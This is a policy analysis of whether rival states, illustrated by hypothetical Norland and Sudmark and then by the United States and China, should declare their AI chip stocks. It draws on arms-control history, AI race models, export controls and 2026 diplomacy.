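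In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect states to face the same temptation with superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that controlled such a system alone could dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everyone. They therefore think that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed likely to produce one.

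They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists. Their ladder of possible actions starts with spying on developers, followed by hidden sabotage, such as making chips fail more often, then open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and then physical attacks. At the top are wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They argue that the threat alone could keep the peace, because no state would start a project that it expected others to wreck.

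*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that such a standoff stays stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly and are able to sabotage them. Declaring a national total of chips would add little of the visibility that matters. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections that would help states distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that serve customers. Norland's 1.25 million H100e could be used for either. If the total jumped to 3 million, Sudmark might suspect a secret project and attack, when Norland had only been buying chips for a popular chatbot.

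A declared total also does limited harm because it doesn't reveal which sites an attacker could target. The risk grows if Sudmark asks for a list of sites so that it can check the total.

### What else openness reveals

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control in general. In their model, one state could arm in secret, and another considers a deal to monitor it. The monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much about the first state's weaknesses that the second would do better to break the deal and attack or build up its own forces.

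Suppose Sudmark needs at least a 70% chance of catching Norland cheating, but any inspection system with a better than 50% chance would reveal enough to make an attack on Norland worthwhile. No level of inspection would suit both sides. If inspections revealed that much only above 90%, any level between 70% and 90% would work. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

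In 1932 the British Admiralty objected to inspections because they might reveal the country's stocks of war material, some of which had fallen dangerously low. Ministers worried less about an attack than that France, which relied on Britain's promise to defend it, might stop believing that promise. Norland could have a similar reason to hide a small stock of chips from its allies.

A rival can misread a refusal to disclose, as the United States did with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office in charge of his security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If Norland refused to declare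 its chips, Sudmark could make the same mistake and treat the silence as evidence of a large stock.

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, monitoring is safer when the sites are civilian and hold few other secrets, and harder when the same equipment has both civilian and military uses. AI chips are a mixed case, because private companies own most of them but some of the buildings that house them are also used for government work.

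Negotiators have sometimes limited what inspections reveal. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union first considered inspections at almost any site, but both decided these would reveal too much. They then agreed on a narrower system, including a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. A random check of serial numbers would be a similar compromise for chips.

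In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that such compromises would stay safe. He argues that a series of harmless-looking reports on computing could reveal a lot once an analyst combined them with data on power use, hiring and supply chains. AI would make that analysis easier. Norland would therefore have to consider what Sudmark might learn from its declarations several years later as well as now.

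### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Nearly equal figures also carry a risk, because each side may think that a little more effort would put it ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of coming second can remove the benefit of waiting, so that states race ahead however terrible the shared disaster might be. Researchers have used two formal models to examine whether knowing more about a rival makes this racing better or worse. In both models, the danger is an accident caused by haste, not a war.

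Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e points if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

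The maximum, μ, sets how much ability matters. If μ is 0.5, a team can gain more by dropping all its precautions than the best team can gain from ability. If μ is 4, ability usually decides the race. Armstrong and his co-authors make three different assumptions about what the teams know, and for each they look for an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

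When two teams know both capabilities, everything depends on the leader's advantage, Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety at least Δ lower than the leader's. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team has no reason to challenge as long as:

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

With full enmity and an advantage of 0.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader with an advantage of 1 or more can take every precaution and still win.

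When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks because they fear they are behind. With two teams and full enmity, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x ÷ 2, up to a maximum of 1. But a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which limits the danger. When teams don't know even their own capability, neither can tell whether reducing safety would change the result.

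Take two teams with full enmity and μ = 2. With no information, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. With private information, the better of two random capabilities averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With public information, averaging over every possible advantage gives:

risk = e/μ − e²/(3μ²) = 1/2 − 1/12 ≈ 42%

This last formula holds for two teams when μ is at least as large as e. The table adds two other settings.

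| Importance of ability (μ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. The last row is an exception, which Armstrong and colleagues also note. When ability matters little and the teams are less hostile, a race with public information can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own strength.

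### Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, because a weaker research team sometimes makes a discovery first. Two states have random capabilities and choose their safety as before, but a higher score now only improves a state's chances:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in score))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 98% at m = 20. Decisiveness tends to be high when researchers know what they have to build and only need to build it before their rivals do.

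If both states know both capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, the equilibrium condition is short:

safety = 1 ÷ (m × own chance of losing), up to a maximum of 1

Two equal states each have a 50% chance of losing. At m = 5, each chooses a safety level of 1 ÷ (5 × 0.5) = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Solving the same equations for unequal states gives the other results below.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Risk at m = 2 | Risk at m = 5 | Risk at m = 10 |
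|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 47% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 8% | 17% | 18% |

In the two more decisive races, the danger is greatest when the states know they are equal and much lower when they know the gap between them is large. With an advantage of 1.0 at m = 5, the leader wins about 80% of the time and takes nearly every precaution. The weaker state is still reckless but rarely wins. In the least decisive race, equal states take no risks, and a gap adds a little danger because the weaker state takes risks.

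Secrecy is dangerous in a different way, because a state that knows it is weak but not how strong its rival is may cut corners in case it is far behind. Which danger is greater depends on decisiveness (m). In one simulation, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu et al. found that public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher. As in the earlier model, the danger was never greater when states knew no one's capability, including their own, than when information was private.

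Four historical cases illustrate the results. In the missile race, the United States wrongly thought it was far behind and took risks to catch up. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in full view of the world, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched one four months later. South Africa developed nuclear weapons secretly and did not set off a race with its rivals. Most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and have accepted a treaty that forbids them to build such weapons. The cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

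Both models also average over all possible gaps, but Norland would be deciding whether to reveal one particular gap and would already have a rough idea of its size. If outside estimates suggested that the two countries were almost equal, the first row of the table would be a better guide than the average.

### Whether a chip count is the information in the models

In these models, capability means how well a team or state can develop the technology. Emery-Xu and his co-authors assume that it comes from existing attributes such as national income and military spending, and a stock of chips would fit that description fairly well. Armstrong and his co-authors define capability more broadly, to include skill. They wrote in 2013 that AI developers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was, so in practice the developers did not know their own capability.

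That is less true in 2026, because developers can predict some of the benefits of more computation and anyone can test a rival's released models. If it were still true, two governments could exchange chip counts and remain close to the case with no information, the safest of the three. Now, a chip count would mainly add a hint of who might pull ahead later, and of the capacity behind any models that a government kept secret.

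Even that hint would be imprecise, since by the earlier estimates a country with a fifth as many chips could be anywhere from 5 to 18 months behind. A planner who sees a fivefold gap might think the race is over when it is close. The weaker side could despair, or the stronger side could relax too soon.

The models also leave out the response that Sudmark would worry about most, because states in them can trade safety for speed but can't increase their capability. Emery-Xu and his co-authors defend this by arguing that such races are too short for a state to raise its military budget very much. But the world's stock of AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a state that learned it was behind could change its position considerably by buying more. Neither model shows whether disclosure would lead it to buy more.

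Much of the disagreement about declaring chips is over whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to dominate the rest. Anyone who agrees should worry about revealing that two rivals are nearly equal. Someone who expects a lead in AI to fade within months, as it often has between companies, should be more hopeful about declarations. Similarly, Daley thinks rivals might welcome the mutual warning from an agreement to monitor computing if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, but that a leader who did expect this would have no reason to take part.

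### What decides the outcome

The same number can calm or alarm a rival, depending on what the rival believed before. A believable declaration by Norland of 1.25 million H100e would reassure Sudmark if it had prepared for 4 million, but alarm it if it had assumed 800,000. If Sudmark's estimates were already close, the figure should change very little. Norland's government could guess which case was likely, because it would know how Sudmark's officials talked about Norland's strength.

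The effect of a gap depends on its size and on how hostile the rivals are. Near equality is dangerous in a decisive race, and a large known gap usually makes the leader more careful. The weaker side is harder to predict. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a model in which a state that is behind avoids using a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker one isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and his co-authors summarise another model in which a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high, perhaps because a bitter rival that is far behind feels it has little to lose.

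Sudmark would need at least two declarations to see whether a gap is growing, and they could support opposite conclusions. Suppose Sudmark has 2.5 million H100e to Norland's 1.25 million, and both stocks grow 2.5-fold in a year. Sudmark still has twice as many, but the difference has risen from 1.25 million to over 3.1 million. A Norlandic official would quote the difference to argue for a bigger budget, or the ratio to calm the rivalry. The ratio is a better guide to relative training capacity, since each improvement in AI tends to need several times more computation.

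If both sides keep growing at steady rates, the time the weaker one needs to catch up is:

years = ln(ratio of stocks) ÷ ln(weaker side's growth ÷ leader's growth)

The table assumes that the leader's stock grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Leader's advantage | Weaker side grows 3-fold a year | Weaker side grows 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1 year | 5 months |
| 2 times | 4 years | 18 months |
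| 8 times | 11 years | 4 years |

If one side has 1.2 times the computing capacity of the other, the weaker side has reason to buy chips quickly, because it could catch up within a year. If the ratio is eight, roughly the American lead over China when capacity is counted by where it is located, trying to catch up by buying chips looks hopeless unless the weaker side can grow much faster. It might then accept its position, look for better training methods, or try to slow the leader down. It would be most tempted by sabotage if it also believed that the leader would soon be impossible to resist.

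A leader can influence that choice by making second place more bearable. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the weaker side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This works only sometimes, and when the rewards for being first are high, whether it can work depends partly on the size of the gap. Honest declarations would help the two governments judge whether it would work, but Sudmark would probably have to make its offer when it revealed its lead, because Norland might otherwise order more chips before the offer came.

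## What the United States and China would gain and risk by declaring

No American or Chinese official has publicly proposed that the two countries exchange figures for their AI chips. Their governments agreed in 2026 to hold talks on AI but have excluded hardware, probably because any discussion of chips quickly turns to American export controls. Those controls also give China good reasons to be vague about the size of its stock.

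### What the two governments have discussed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to open talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports.

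The channel still lacked detail two months later. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wanted to know whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, outlined plans to discuss testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

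Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks, and Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. To exchange chip counts, the two countries would have to put far more in writing, starting with a unit and a counting rule. The two presidents plan to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

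Hardware does not appear to be on the agenda. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in May that the Beijing meeting had not covered chip export controls. In September he said that the American side had taken all national security export controls "off the table" in that week's trade talks, and that nobody raised them when Bessent discussed AI with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China's official summary of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips either, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, although Washington had announced its rule on remote access three days earlier.

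Greer was talking about the controls, so his remarks don't rule out a private conversation about stocks. But the two subjects are hard to separate. At US-China talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side tied progress to removing the controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Leaving chips out of the 2026 talks may have made those talks possible.

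Specialists expect little more in the near term. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He suggests "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents and growing from there. At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. A chip declaration would supply some of that data. American negotiators had an easier start with SALT I because they had already counted the Soviet silos from above.

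### Who would learn more

American companies tell investors how much they spend on data centres, and some disclose how much power they have. Chinese planners can therefore estimate the American stock reasonably well without Washington's help. American planners can only place China's stock between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100e, including chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

With 14.4 million H100e, the United States would be ahead of China by a factor of eight on the lower Chinese figure and three on the higher one. A 10% error in the American figure would change the ratio much less, from 8 to between 7.2 and 8.8. That error would still amount to 1.4 million H100e, more than three quarters of what ChinaTalk finds on Chinese territory. Beijing would therefore learn something from an American declaration, but less than it would reveal in its own.

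Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that talks with China show Washington how the country develops AI and where it succeeds and fails. Without them, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her remarks would give Chinese officials who read them a reason to disclose as few figures as possible.

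Like China, the Soviet Union was secretive and had more to reveal, yet it handed over its launcher numbers in 1979. In return it got a treaty that limited American forces. A chip declaration by itself would give China no such limit, so the United States would probably have to offer something else.

### The precedent of China's nuclear forces

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. Outside estimates give it more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Beijing wants those two countries to make substantial cuts before they ask it to accept limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen but set no date for it, and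 that their declaration did not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals.

Beijing's argument about unequal arsenals concerns limits, and a country could in principle reject limits and still publish its numbers. On publication, Chinese diplomats have long argued that a state's intentions matter more than its numbers, and they point to China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese strategists also think uncertainty protects a small force, because an attacker who doesn't know how many missiles China has can't be sure of destroying them all.

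The argument about unequal arsenals would easily apply to chips, because the United States has a roughly eightfold advantage in both warheads and chips, when chips are counted by location. If Washington ever proposed a ceiling on computing capacity, Beijing could ask it to cut its capacity first. Chinese officials might also refuse a declaration that set no limits, because they saw it as a step towards a ceiling.

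The argument that secrecy helps weapons survive an attack applies less well to chips. A large data centre is hard to hide because it stays in one place and needs a visible power supply, and its ability to survive an attack wouldn't deter one. Secrecy about chips mainly protects the ways China gets them.

China is also already more open about computing than about warheads. It publishes a national total for computing capacity, and would probably object only if asked what types of chips that total includes and where they came from.

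### How export controls punish candour

Inspectors would want China to list its chips by type, which is also the most incriminating kind of declaration for China. Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. American officials would therefore treat every newer Blackwell chip on China's list as evidence that somebody had broken American law. Serial numbers would help them find out who, just as they helped Gigabyte trace a rack in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia.

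Even a bare total would give a lot away, because American analysts could subtract what they already know:

smuggled chips = chips in China − legal imports − chips made in China

Suppose China declared 1.82 million H100e on its territory. ChinaTalk estimates legal imports at about 0.46 million and Chinese production at 0.56 to 1.10 million. Subtracting both would leave 0.26 to 0.80 million smuggled H100e, a range less than half as wide as ChinaTalk's present one. American officials could use this estimate to decide how much to spend on enforcement, though prosecutors couldn't use it to charge anyone.

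Washington could also use China's figures to guide new controls. Greer has said that the American rules change over time and depend partly on "what the Chinese can already do", according to The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*. If China declared many domestic chips, supporters of the Match Act could cite the figure in Congress. That bill would press Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China. A large count of rented chips might lead Washington to tighten the remote access rule.

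This obstacle may shrink as China makes more of its own chips, because the government would have less to hide if most of the country's hardware were domestic. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026. Smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the capacity that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China. If smuggling stopped, adding the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026 would cut that share to about 17%.

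### Three possible Chinese totals

Neither government has said how it would react to a declaration, so the responses below are inferred from their interests and recent behaviour. The table assumes that China honestly declares all the chips its developers can use. The time lag assumes that the computation needed for a given level of AI falls by a factor of six each year. The last column assumes that each part of ChinaTalk's estimate lies at the same point in its range as the total.

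| True Chinese total (H100e) | American stock relative to China's | Chinese lag | Smuggled chips (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 8 times | 14 months | 0.2 million |
| 2.8 million | 5 times | 11 months | 0.5 million |
| 4.8 million | 3 times | 7 months | 1.3 million |

A Chinese declaration near the bottom of the range, at 1.8 million chips, would please the American officials who designed the export controls, because they could cite it as evidence that the policy works and should be kept. They might also doubt the number, since a government with 3 million hidden chips would want to declare 1.8 million too. If they did believe it, they would have to explain how Chinese models had stayed so close to American ones with so little hardware, and might conclude that distillation mattered more than chips.

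In a declaration, Beijing would be admitting a weakness that is already fairly well known. The Standard reported that many Chinese AI services were already rationing access in the spring because they lacked computing power, and Bessent says openly that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. The admission could still hurt Chinese companies that want to sell AI services abroad.

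A Chinese declaration of 2.8 million H100e, the middle case, would confirm what outsiders already believed and would probably do the most to calm the rivalry. American planners who had prepared for 4.8 million could drop 2 million H100e from their assumptions. The confirmed figure would give both governments a baseline for tracking later changes, though they might question whether the declaration had been worth the effort. The half a million smuggled H100e would still be awkward unless China declared only the total.

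A total of 4.8 million, near the top of the range, would divide policymakers in Washington. Chip companies could argue that the controls had failed and had only cost them sales. Supporters of the controls could argue that enforcement had failed and needed more money and wider rules. The supporters seem more likely to prevail, because when American officials recently saw that Chinese companies were renting restricted chips abroad, they extended the controls to cover those rentals.

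Beijing might enjoy showing that the controls had not held it back. But in this case almost two thirds of the total would be rented (about 1.8 million H100e) or smuggled (1.3 million), and new American rules could threaten both. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects China to respond to any new controls by restricting rare earth exports. The two countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An honest declaration could help to end the truce.

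China therefore has reasons to refuse to declare its stock both when it is very small and when it is very large, so American analysts could infer little from a refusal.

### American objections and the countries in between

American companies would object to a list by chip type because a line for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium would come close to publishing that company's output. Outside estimates for Trainium are especially uncertain, so Amazon's competitors would learn something from the true number. A single national total would protect companies much better.

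The danger of attack would come mainly from the list of sites that inspectors would need. The United States would take on some of this risk to confirm a figure that China can already estimate. That is justified only if China's declaration is worth much more to the United States than the US declaration is to China.

Politics may be a bigger barrier than either concern. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A declaration would not regulate anything, but the government would need a legal way to make companies report their chips, and opponents could call that a first step toward regulation. Chan thinks Trump has slightly more room to approve talks because he is confident that America is ahead.

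Countries that host large sites would have their own interests. If China listed its rented chips by country, Malaysian operators could lose either their Chinese customers or their supply of American chips. Malaysia would therefore have good reason to ask China to give one figure for all foreign sites. The UAE might prefer to be named, since it has promoted its campus as proof of the country's importance, but being named would also draw attention to a possible target.

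Neither the United States nor China could promise inspections at sites in other countries without the host's consent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles raised the same problem, because many of the American missiles were in Western Europe. The United States signed a separate agreement with the five host countries so that Soviet inspectors could visit. Malaysia and the UAE would probably want a similar agreement, and could ask for a guaranteed supply of chips in return.

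### Private figures, public figures and ranges

If the two governments shared the numbers only with each other, companies' competitors would not see them and China would not have to admit weakness publicly. Under New START, the United States and Russia published brief totals and kept most of the detail confidential.

But confidentiality would not prevent what China probably fears most, which is that the United States would use a Chinese declaration for export controls. Bessent speaks for the United States on AI risks, and his agency and Secretary of State Marco Rubio's both worked on the latest curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A declaration would therefore go straight to the people who decide what China may buy. Washington could promise not to use the figures for export enforcement, but Beijing could not check. If prosecutors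 charged a smuggler six months later, they could say the lead came from somewhere else.

Exchanging declarations publicly would help each leader answer domestic critics who claim that the rival has far more computing capacity. But journalists and legislators could quote the gap between the two countries, and neither government could quietly correct a mistake. The first country to declare may also get no declaration in return. The United States announced in 2010 that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile, and China still hasn't published a figure for its own.

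With chips the positions are reversed, because China already has a public figure and the United States does not. Washington could respond with one in the same unit. Its 14.4 million H100e would come to:

14.4 million × 989 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 14,200 EFLOP/s at 16 bits

That is about nine times the 1,590 EFLOP/s that China reported for the end of 2025. The two governments could then add notes on precision, whether they counted stored chips, and how much of each total they had estimated. This would probably be the easiest way to start, because nobody would have to discuss smuggling and outsiders already have a good idea of both totals.

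Ranges would let each side reveal even less. Britain does something similar with nuclear weapons, for which it states a ceiling of 260 warheads and doesn't say how many it has. For chips, the two governments could agree on bands that double in size, such as 1 to 2 million H100e, 2 to 4 million, 4 to 8 million and 8 to 16 million. The United States would be in the top band. American analysts could combine China's band with the outside estimate:

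| True Chinese total (H100e) | Declared band | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 1 to 2 million | 1.8 to 2 million |
| 2.8 million | 2 to 4 million | 2 to 4 million |
| 4.8 million | 4 to 8 million | 4 to 4.8 million |

The same bands would reveal much more in the extreme cases than in the middle one. A Chinese negotiator who knew the true total would therefore argue over where the bands should begin. If the total were 1.8 million, for example, a band from 1.5 to 3 million would hide the weakness better.

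Bands would conceal smuggling fairly well, since subtracting legal imports and domestic production from such a wide range would leave almost any number of smuggled chips possible. China's stock would also stay within a band longer than the American stock. If China's stock grows by half each year, roughly the pace implied by Huawei's expected output, it would take about 21 months to double and cross a whole band. If the American stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it would outgrow the top band within about six weeks of the end-2025 count.
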